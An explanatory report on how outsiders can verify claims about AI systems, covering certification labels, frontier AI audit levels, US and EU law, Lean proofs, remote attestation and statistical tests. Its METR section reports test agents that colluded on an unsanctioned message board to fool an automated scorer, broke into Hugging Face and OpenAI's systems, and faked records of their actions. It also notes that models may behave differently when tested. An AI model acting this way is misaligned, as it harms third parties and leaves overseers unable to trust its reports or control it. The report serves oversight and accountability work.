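A system can carry the CE mark without a check by an outsider. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, can assess the systems themselves, but many medical devices need an outside assessor. When an outside body has taken part, its identification number appears beside the mark, but few patients would know to look for it.

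These rules do not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, and says the delay will allow time to publish the standards that explain how to comply. Other parts of the Act are already in force, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

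If a high-risk system hasn't passed the EU AI Act's assessment at the end of 2026, a buyer can't conclude anything from that. A medical AI product may already have a CE mark, but it would have earned it under the EU's rules for medical devices.

### Whether labels launder reputations

Critics of labels worry that a company can use a narrow certificate to improve its general reputation. For example, a developer could put its management-system certificate next to a picture of its classifier and, without saying anything false, let buyers assume that someone had tested the classifier. The company also usually pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason not to be too strict.

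Older research shows that people do misread seals in this way. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal was meant to assure customers about a shop's business and security practices, but it led them to expect better products. Houston and Taylor called this an "expectation gap". If a product then disappoints customers, they may come to distrust the seal as well.

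Defenders of labels can reply that certifiers have reputations to protect, and that a label can state its limits. The description of the certified FinBot stated the label's limits in one sentence, and people trusted that FinBot no more than the unlabelled one. Without labels, most people would not inspect the evidence themselves. They would probably go by the brand, the website's design or last year's returns, which can be worse guides. A good label also lets thousands of people benefit from one careful check.

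The defence based on reputation works only if people notice failures and trace them to the certifier. They might do so after a plane crash, but a patient whose melanoma is missed may never learn that the classifier was at fault, let alone who certified it. The criticism is therefore most serious for management-system certificates displayed beside a product, where what the certifier checked differs most from what a buyer assumes was checked.

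The FinBot results suggest that a carefully worded label may do little to win over consumers, but they don't show how people respond to a vague one. Professional buyers might also react differently. A hospital may require suppliers to have a certificate, and a manager may value it mainly as protection from blame if something goes wrong. Such a buyer has little reason to ask what the certificate covers. A certificate would be harder to misuse if it named the product version, test, date, assessor and funder. Those details would also help a hospital see whether its three endorsements all came from the same test.

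## Independent audits of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems make claims that few buyers could check, for example that their safeguards work, that nobody has stolen their models, or that a new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. Certificates for products and management systems cover only a small part of these claims. An independent auditor can check more of them, but only if the company shares unpublished information.

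### Why publication is not enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness alone can't show outsiders how far to trust AI developers. Some of the information they would need is secret for good reasons. If a developer explained exactly how its filter recognises requests for help with hacking, attackers could use the explanation to get past it. Developers already withhold some details of the chemical and biological threats they plan for. They may also use some of their riskiest systems only inside the company, where outside testers can't reach them.

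Most readers couldn't interpret a developer's test results, even if they were reported truthfully. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests. To interpret that figure, a reader would need to know how skilled the testers were, whether the model's training included similar requests, whether customers use the version that was tested, and what bad results, if any, the company left out.

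Companies also have reasons to judge their own work leniently. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. Even without this pressure, a team can persuade itself that its doubts are unfounded.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to push for external audits (Fortune, 2026). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain work if audits became common. Having a stake in audits doesn't make their argument wrong, but their estimates of what audits can achieve deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's claims about its model.

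### What an audit examines

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" systems are general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

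The audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour that nobody intended, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It should also cover the whole company. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled, while staff use a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions. Or the chatbot might be very well protected against misuse, while the company stores the underlying model carelessly. A thief who copied the model could then run it without the chatbot's safeguards.

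The definition refers to standards, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier systems. Until such criteria exist, an auditor may often have to judge a company against its own policy, so a company with an undemanding policy could pass easily.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The costs and dates they give for the levels are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin soon.

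| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

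At *level 1*, the auditor sends questions to several versions of one system, reads its written reasoning and can switch some safety filters on and off. The company also supplies a few internal documents and lets the auditor interview key staff. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, including those about training. The findings can support a conclusion such as "in three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack". They provide little information about the company's other systems, and the auditor could miss an ability that takes great skill to bring out. People in some other fields wouldn't call such a brief check an audit.

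At *level 2*, the auditor can examine some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computing power. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. These checks can support the conclusion that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They can also reveal that the company was careless or reported only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

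At *level 3*, auditors have full access to the models and training data, continuous access to internal messages about safety, and authority to examine any decision. Someone other than the developer pays for the audit. The auditors could conclude that the company had carried out no secret training above an agreed size. That conclusion still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

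*Level 4* is for cases where a well-resourced company might be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice and check the computer hardware. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying arms control treaties and suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it. Auditors would still have to assume that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat and that well-studied encryption has no unknown flaws.

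The levels describe how confident the auditor is in its findings, so a level 3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily mistake the levels for safety ratings, though, since people already assume that seals and certificates cover more than the certifier checked.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. Their examples include METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and several of Brundage's co-authors work there. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and said that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

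There is no clear sign that this had changed by December 2026. Even by the hopeful estimate, level 3 is still in the future. Level 2 is harder to judge because its expected date has passed, but METR's prominent investigation of OpenAI that summer was much shorter and narrower than level 2 requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California will still need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

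### Following one claim through an audit

Suppose a developer claims that a filter against hacking requests is active in every deployment of its model. An auditor could check the claim in six steps:

1. *Definition.* The auditor and the company agree on what counts as a deployment. It might or might not include versions built for one customer, or those that only the company's own staff use.
2. *Documents.* The company hands over a list of 400 deployments, its release checklists and a record of every exception to the rule.
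3. *Interviews.* The auditor asks engineers separately how someone could turn the filter off, and when anyone last did. If two of them remember an exception that isn't in the record, the auditor has found a problem.
4. *System access.* The auditor sends hacking requests to live deployments and to a copy of the model without the filter. If both refuse, the refusals may come from the model's training, and the test doesn't show that the filter works.
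5. *Sampling.* The auditor, not the company, picks 60 of the 400 deployments at random and tests them. The filter is active in all 60.
6. *Conclusion and expiry.* The auditor reports the result, the date and the assumptions behind it. The finding expires after 90 days, or sooner if the company changes the filter or adds a deployment.

If the filter is active in all 60 deployments sampled at random from the 400, the auditor can say that it is probably active in the great majority of them, but not that it is active in every one. If 20 of the 400 had no filter, a sample of 60 would miss all of them less than 4% of the time. If only four had no filter, the sample would miss them all 52% of the time. An automated check of all 400 would show whether the filter is active in every deployment.

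The auditor also can't sample a deployment that isn't on the company's list. At level 1, the auditor mostly has to trust that list. At level 2, the auditor could compare it with records of computing power, since a missing deployment would still use some. The auditor would need level 3 or 4 to have a good chance of finding a system that the company was deliberately hiding.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

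In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26. It covered one incident and was not an audit of the company, but it shows what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access.

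The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

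METR's main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents mainly seem to have wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that, unknown to the people who wrote them, were impossible.
- Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.
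- About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better ones.

Before this, outsiders had relied mainly on accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved. The new account came from people who had read the raw records and taken no fee. It gave outsiders much better reason to believe, for example, that the agents had cooperated on a large scale and that trying to fool the scorer was a major motive. The same claims would have been less convincing from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how the public understood the incident.

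METR also checked whether its evidence was complete. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is far better evidence than OpenAI's assurance alone, but METR could get it only because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, beyond the two days originally planned.

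The analysis is less reliable. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. The investigators had too little time to check everything by hand.

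The incident also shows why the definition of a deployment matters. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public, but OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking requests for this test. An auditor could have found those filters active in every public product and still missed the test, where the agents ran without them. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the agreement didn't allow METR to assess this.

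The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards more generally, its plans to prevent a repeat, and events after July 13, when agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but METR hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident about what the agents had done by July 13, but couldn't conclude from METR's work that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

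According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need much more, including the ability to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier incidents.

### Payment and dependence

Like certifiers, auditors are usually paid by the company they check. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing as a warning. They blame disasters such as Enron on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts for years.

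Enron doesn't quite fit that description. It paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and roughly half of that was for work other than auditing. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but that rule would not have applied to Enron. Another of Brundage and colleagues' proposals, a strict separation between auditing and consulting, would have been more relevant.

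A limit on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client would also be hard to apply to frontier AI, because there are few developers. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees and no other business would get 20% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the companies they audit. They would prefer that developers didn't pay auditors directly, and want progress towards such a system by the end of 2026.

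METR's experience suggests that changing who pays for audits wouldn't be enough. METR took no fee, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future had influenced its wording and redactions. It stood by its conclusions. A legal right of access would do more than a change in who pays to reduce the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with companies.

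OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from METR's report, so the parties sensibly let METR state at the top whether it thought anything important was missing that it had been unable to describe. METR said there was nothing beyond what the report explicitly noted. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to rely on OpenAI's word.

### Shopping, stale findings and deception

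A developer that can choose its auditor can keep looking until it finds a lenient one. Suppose a bad developer has a 30% chance of passing with any one auditor and a good developer has a 95% chance. If each can try three auditors and publish only a favourable report, the bad developer has a 66% chance of getting one, and the good developer is almost certain to get one. A buyer who began with even odds and saw a published pass could be only 60% confident that the developer is good, compared with 76% if each developer had a single attempt.

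Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor. They also want a public site that names each company's lead auditor and gives the auditor's latest conclusions. The site would work better if it also listed each audit as soon as it began, because a company could not then quietly abandon one that was going badly.

Findings also go out of date, because a developer might change its model, its filters or the tools its agents can use within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different things at different speeds. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine new models and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that change constantly. A finding would no longer count once one of its assumptions stopped being true. It is hard to decide which changes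 matter, and there is no agreement on that yet. If every small update cancelled a finding, companies and auditors would soon ignore the rule.

Deliberate deception is the hardest problem for auditors. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud. To make fraud harder, Brundage and colleagues propose tracking computing power, checking randomly chosen logs, and protecting and rewarding employees who report wrongdoing. When a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should assume the worst. That assumption is fair when the auditor knows the company has the information.

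The faked transcripts in METR's investigation also raise the possibility that the company is honest but its AI system has altered the records. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An auditor can't solve either problem just by trusting the company's staff.

Auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, with private firms doing the audits and governments approving the standards. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and that no single institution should have too much power over AI. Government inspectors, however, don't depend on the companies they inspect for future business. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States already test some models before release,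 and developers have fixed problems the institutes found.

### What the law requires

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Both apply mainly to *large frontier developers*, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same language as California's on this point. These companies must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030.

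California added two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, and the new laws establish a state registry, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that the company had an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

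Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July, that will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explain any failure, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

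An Illinois audit will mainly show whether a company followed the law and its own published safety framework, and a company with an undemanding framework could still pass. The developer also hires the auditor, so it can still shop for a lenient one, and the auditor still depends on it for payment. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, about what a level 2 audit might cost, and $3 million for later ones. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the embarrassment of failing to produce an audit may matter more than the fine.

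Other states may follow. A New York State Senate bill provides for a third-party verifier to report each year on whether a large developer has complied with its own framework and whether its redactions were proper. Checking the redactions would be especially useful because outsiders can't tell what a company has removed. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would put outside auditors inside the largest AI companies.

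The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice generally also agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Because there are so few qualified auditors, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

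## Technical checks: proofs, attestation and statistical tests

Readers of an audit report have to trust the auditor. For a few narrow claims, they can instead run their own check, or rely on mathematics or hardware that the developer can't easily influence. They still have to trust something, but it may be much smaller than a company, such as a short program, a chip or a definition.

### Answers that carry their own check

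A mathematician can use a proof written by an AI system without trusting the system, provided that a computer has checked the proof. One common tool for this is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. In the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, experts certified the proof after four checks:

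1. *The statement is right.* Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported file.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib, and they matched.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. This file is inert data, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

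The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. A number theorist can read that one line and let the computer check the other 17 million.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64. Finding a proof can take much more time and money. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the mathematics of fluids, and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price that Willison gives on his blog. Putting the result into Lean took another 17 hours.

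The most common weakness in a proof checked by Lean is probably that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the false version as a statement, but it would not accept any proof of it. A proof can also be valid but establish something less interesting than the reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

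A proof can also exploit a loophole in the proof checker. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, faster, by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text operation for which the two methods disagreed about whether a piece of text was empty. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so this was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had to rely on the compiler, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed this. Alpöge's proof used one of the affected versions of Lean, but Sutherland found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on the compiler.

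Bugs in the kernel are more serious. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that exploited such a bug. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. An independent checker did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in that checker, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Two checkers therefore protect less well against someone who deliberately looks for flaws in both than against ordinary mistakes.

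*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a proof checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory, which few mathematicians doubt. Breitner also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### Proofs about software and networks

People can also prove things about how a program behaves. *Formal verification* aims to establish statements of this form:

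For every input *x*, if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*x*)).

Here *f* is the program, *P* says which inputs the claim covers, and *Q* says what must be true of the output. For a robo-adviser, *P* could be "this client is averse to risk" and *Q* could be "the recommended portfolio is low-risk". As Tausch and colleagues explain, a program called a solver then either proves the statement or returns a counterexample, such as a cautious client who would get a risky portfolio. Ordinary testing covers only the clients that somebody thought to try. (The investors in their experiment were no more trusting of a verified adviser than of an unlabelled one.)

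A proof about a neural network can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a very small network calculates a score, 3*a* − 2*b*, and raises an alarm whenever the score is above 0.5. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the network raises the alarm for every input in that range. For networks with many layers, the calculated range of scores often becomes too wide to be useful, and exact methods can take far too long. These techniques have mostly worked on networks much smaller than a modern chatbot. They also need a precise condition on the output, and nobody has written a formula for "gives safe medical advice".

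Ordinary software is more suitable. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, working with the formal verification company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of the guarantee, which fit the general form:

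- *f* is one of 239 small test programs that call the libraries.
- *P* is that the input is smaller than 64 MB.
- *Q* is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Testing could never establish this, because even a 16-byte input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

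Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic says such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, so attempting the proofs was useful even where the original code could not pass verification.

Users still have to trust the mathematical model of the computer. These proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Many servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code, so the proofs don't directly cover them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering an x86 Linux program from start to finish. Both projects verify the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

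The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the output is correct. An image library that returned a blank picture for every photograph would still satisfy *Q*, because it would never crash.

Another gap appears when people verify a simplified description of the code instead of the code itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model describe a piece of software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but note that unless the description matches the software, a proof about the description doesn't show that the software is correct. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes writing the right description and the right claim to prove. Their company sells verification services, but the argument is sound regardless. Keles (2026)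 is otherwise very optimistic about the field, but similarly warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

### Hardware that signs a record

A hospital that has tested version 2.1 of a melanoma classifier may want to know that its supplier is still running version 2.1. *Remote attestation* uses a chip to answer that kind of question. The chip contains a secret signing key, and its manufacturer vouches for the key. A typical check has five steps:

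1. The supplier, or an auditor who has inspected the system, publishes a *hash* of the code and model. A hash is a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads, and that software does the same for the model.
3. The hospital sends a random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old record.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
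5. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the hardware records only the software, the supplier could load a different model without changing the record.

Attestation takes little extra computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the protected mode that such checks rely on slows hardware down. On Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, it reduced the amount of work the chip completed by 4% to 8%, and by less for larger jobs. On ordinary processors, the reduction was below 10%, and responses took up to 20% longer.

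Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs a safety test inside the same kind of protected hardware. The auditor doesn't see the model, the developer doesn't see the test questions, and outsiders get a signed result. Such hardware could also help the auditor in the earlier example check whether a filter was active in all 400 deployments, because each deployment on the company's list could send a signed record.

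The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In October 2025, researchers showed in *TEE.fail* that this assumption can be wrong. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They used it to recover signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them forge attestations, including for AI work on Nvidia chips. Intel and AMD don't intend their protections to stop this kind of physical attack.

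This attack requires physical access to the server, which makes it impractical for most criminals. But the supplier, or the cloud company it rents from, has that access, and the supplier is the party the hospital is trying to check. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless supplier or an outside hacker, but less well against an operator willing to tamper with its own machines. Cameras, seals and surprise inspections could make tampering harder, though the hospital would then have to trust the inspectors.

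### Proofs that keep the model secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an AI model, the developer first publishes a *commitment*, which hides the model but makes any later change to it detectable. The developer can then prove that the committed model produced a particular answer and, by doing this for every question in a test, prove the model's score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed such proofs of test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

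A calculation can be checked without repeating it. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a developer says that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. The usual method takes about a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. This takes about 300 million multiplications, and if *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks of this general kind, and also hide the model's numbers.

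The user's check is quick, but the developer pays a high price to produce the proof:

| System | Model | Time to produce one proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | Under 25 seconds |

Running either model without a proof takes a small fraction of that time. At 15 minutes per proof, a test with 1,000 questions would occupy one machine for more than ten days. Such delays might be acceptable for one important test score, but not for every chatbot answer. Proof times have been falling quickly, however. The zkGPT paper reports a system about 185 times as fast as one presented the year before.

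Unlike attestation, a cryptographic proof doesn't require anyone to trust the developer's hardware, but users still have to trust the cryptography and the software that turns the model into equations. A missing equation could allow a developer to prove something false. Proof systems also generally use whole numbers, so developers have to round the model's calculations, and the proof covers the rounded version. If the company serves customers with a faster version, its answers may differ slightly from the rounded version's.

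A developer can also mislead people with a valid proof. It could commit to a careful model, prove that model's excellent score, and then serve customers a cheaper model. To rule that out, customers would need proofs for the answers they receive, or some other way to check which model they were getting. A proven score also means little if the model was trained on the test questions.

### Testing whether a paid service uses the advertised model

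Many people use AI models through a company that runs them on its own computers and charges for each request. The company could save money by quietly using a smaller model, or by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Customers can test for this without the company's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) describe a method in *Model Equality Testing*:

1. The customer chooses a set of prompts and gets several answers to each from the service.
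2. The customer gets answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of the advertised model.
3. A program measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups.
4. If the groups differ by more than chance would normally produce, the customer concludes that the service isn't running the reference model.

The answers vary even when the model is the same, so the test has to compare patterns across many answers. Gao and colleagues compare two answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matches. They then combine the averages:

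difference = (similarity within the service's answers) + (similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups)

If all three similarities are 0.50, the difference is 0. If the similarity between the groups is only 0.42, the difference is 0.16.

Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, then tried it on models they had altered, for example by storing their numbers less precisely or adding a watermark. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical (median) alteration 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 seemed to serve models that differed from the ones Meta had released. If all 31 had served the right models, the test would be expected to raise only one or two false alarms.

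The test would cost about one cent at $1 per million tokens, since 25 prompts with ten 50-token answers each would generate 12,500 tokens. The customer also needs a trustworthy reference copy of the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model such as Llama, but customers can't run a model that its developer keeps secret. They could compare this month's answers with last month's, but that would only reveal a change.

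A positive result also doesn't prove fraud. The service may have added its own instructions to each prompt or chosen settings that run faster and are almost as good. A customer might reasonably not mind if the answers were still accurate enough for the task.

A dishonest service can hide by substituting the model only some of the time. If it uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the expected difference in Gao and colleagues' formula falls by a factor of 100, from 0.16 to 0.0016, and the customer would need many more answers to detect the substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this and other evasions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests based only on text have difficulty detecting subtle or adaptive substitution. A service might also recognise test prompts and send only those to the right model. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigns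 to each token work better, but many services don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues suggest attestation as a possible solution, but customers would then depend on the hardware again.

### From a proven statement to what someone needs

Each of these methods checks a precise statement, but someone still has to argue that it is the statement a particular person needs checked. This is true even in mathematics. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's code for the proof checker Lean covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. According to Anthropic's own paper, AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared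 its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean can confirm that each proof is valid, but a reader who cares about the announced theorem still has to check how it relates to the one in the code.

The distance is greater for the patient with dark skin who is considering a melanoma classifier:

| Method | What it could establish | What she would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking answer | Nothing, because a diagnosis has no proof for a computer to check | Whether the diagnosis is right |
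| Formal verification | Slightly brightening a given photo never changes the result | Whether the result was right to begin with |
| Remote attestation | Version 2.1 analysed her photo | How well version 2.1 works on dark skin |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model scored 90% on a fixed set of images | How many of the images showed dark skin |
| Statistical test | The online service responds like version 2.1 | Whether version 2.1 is good enough |

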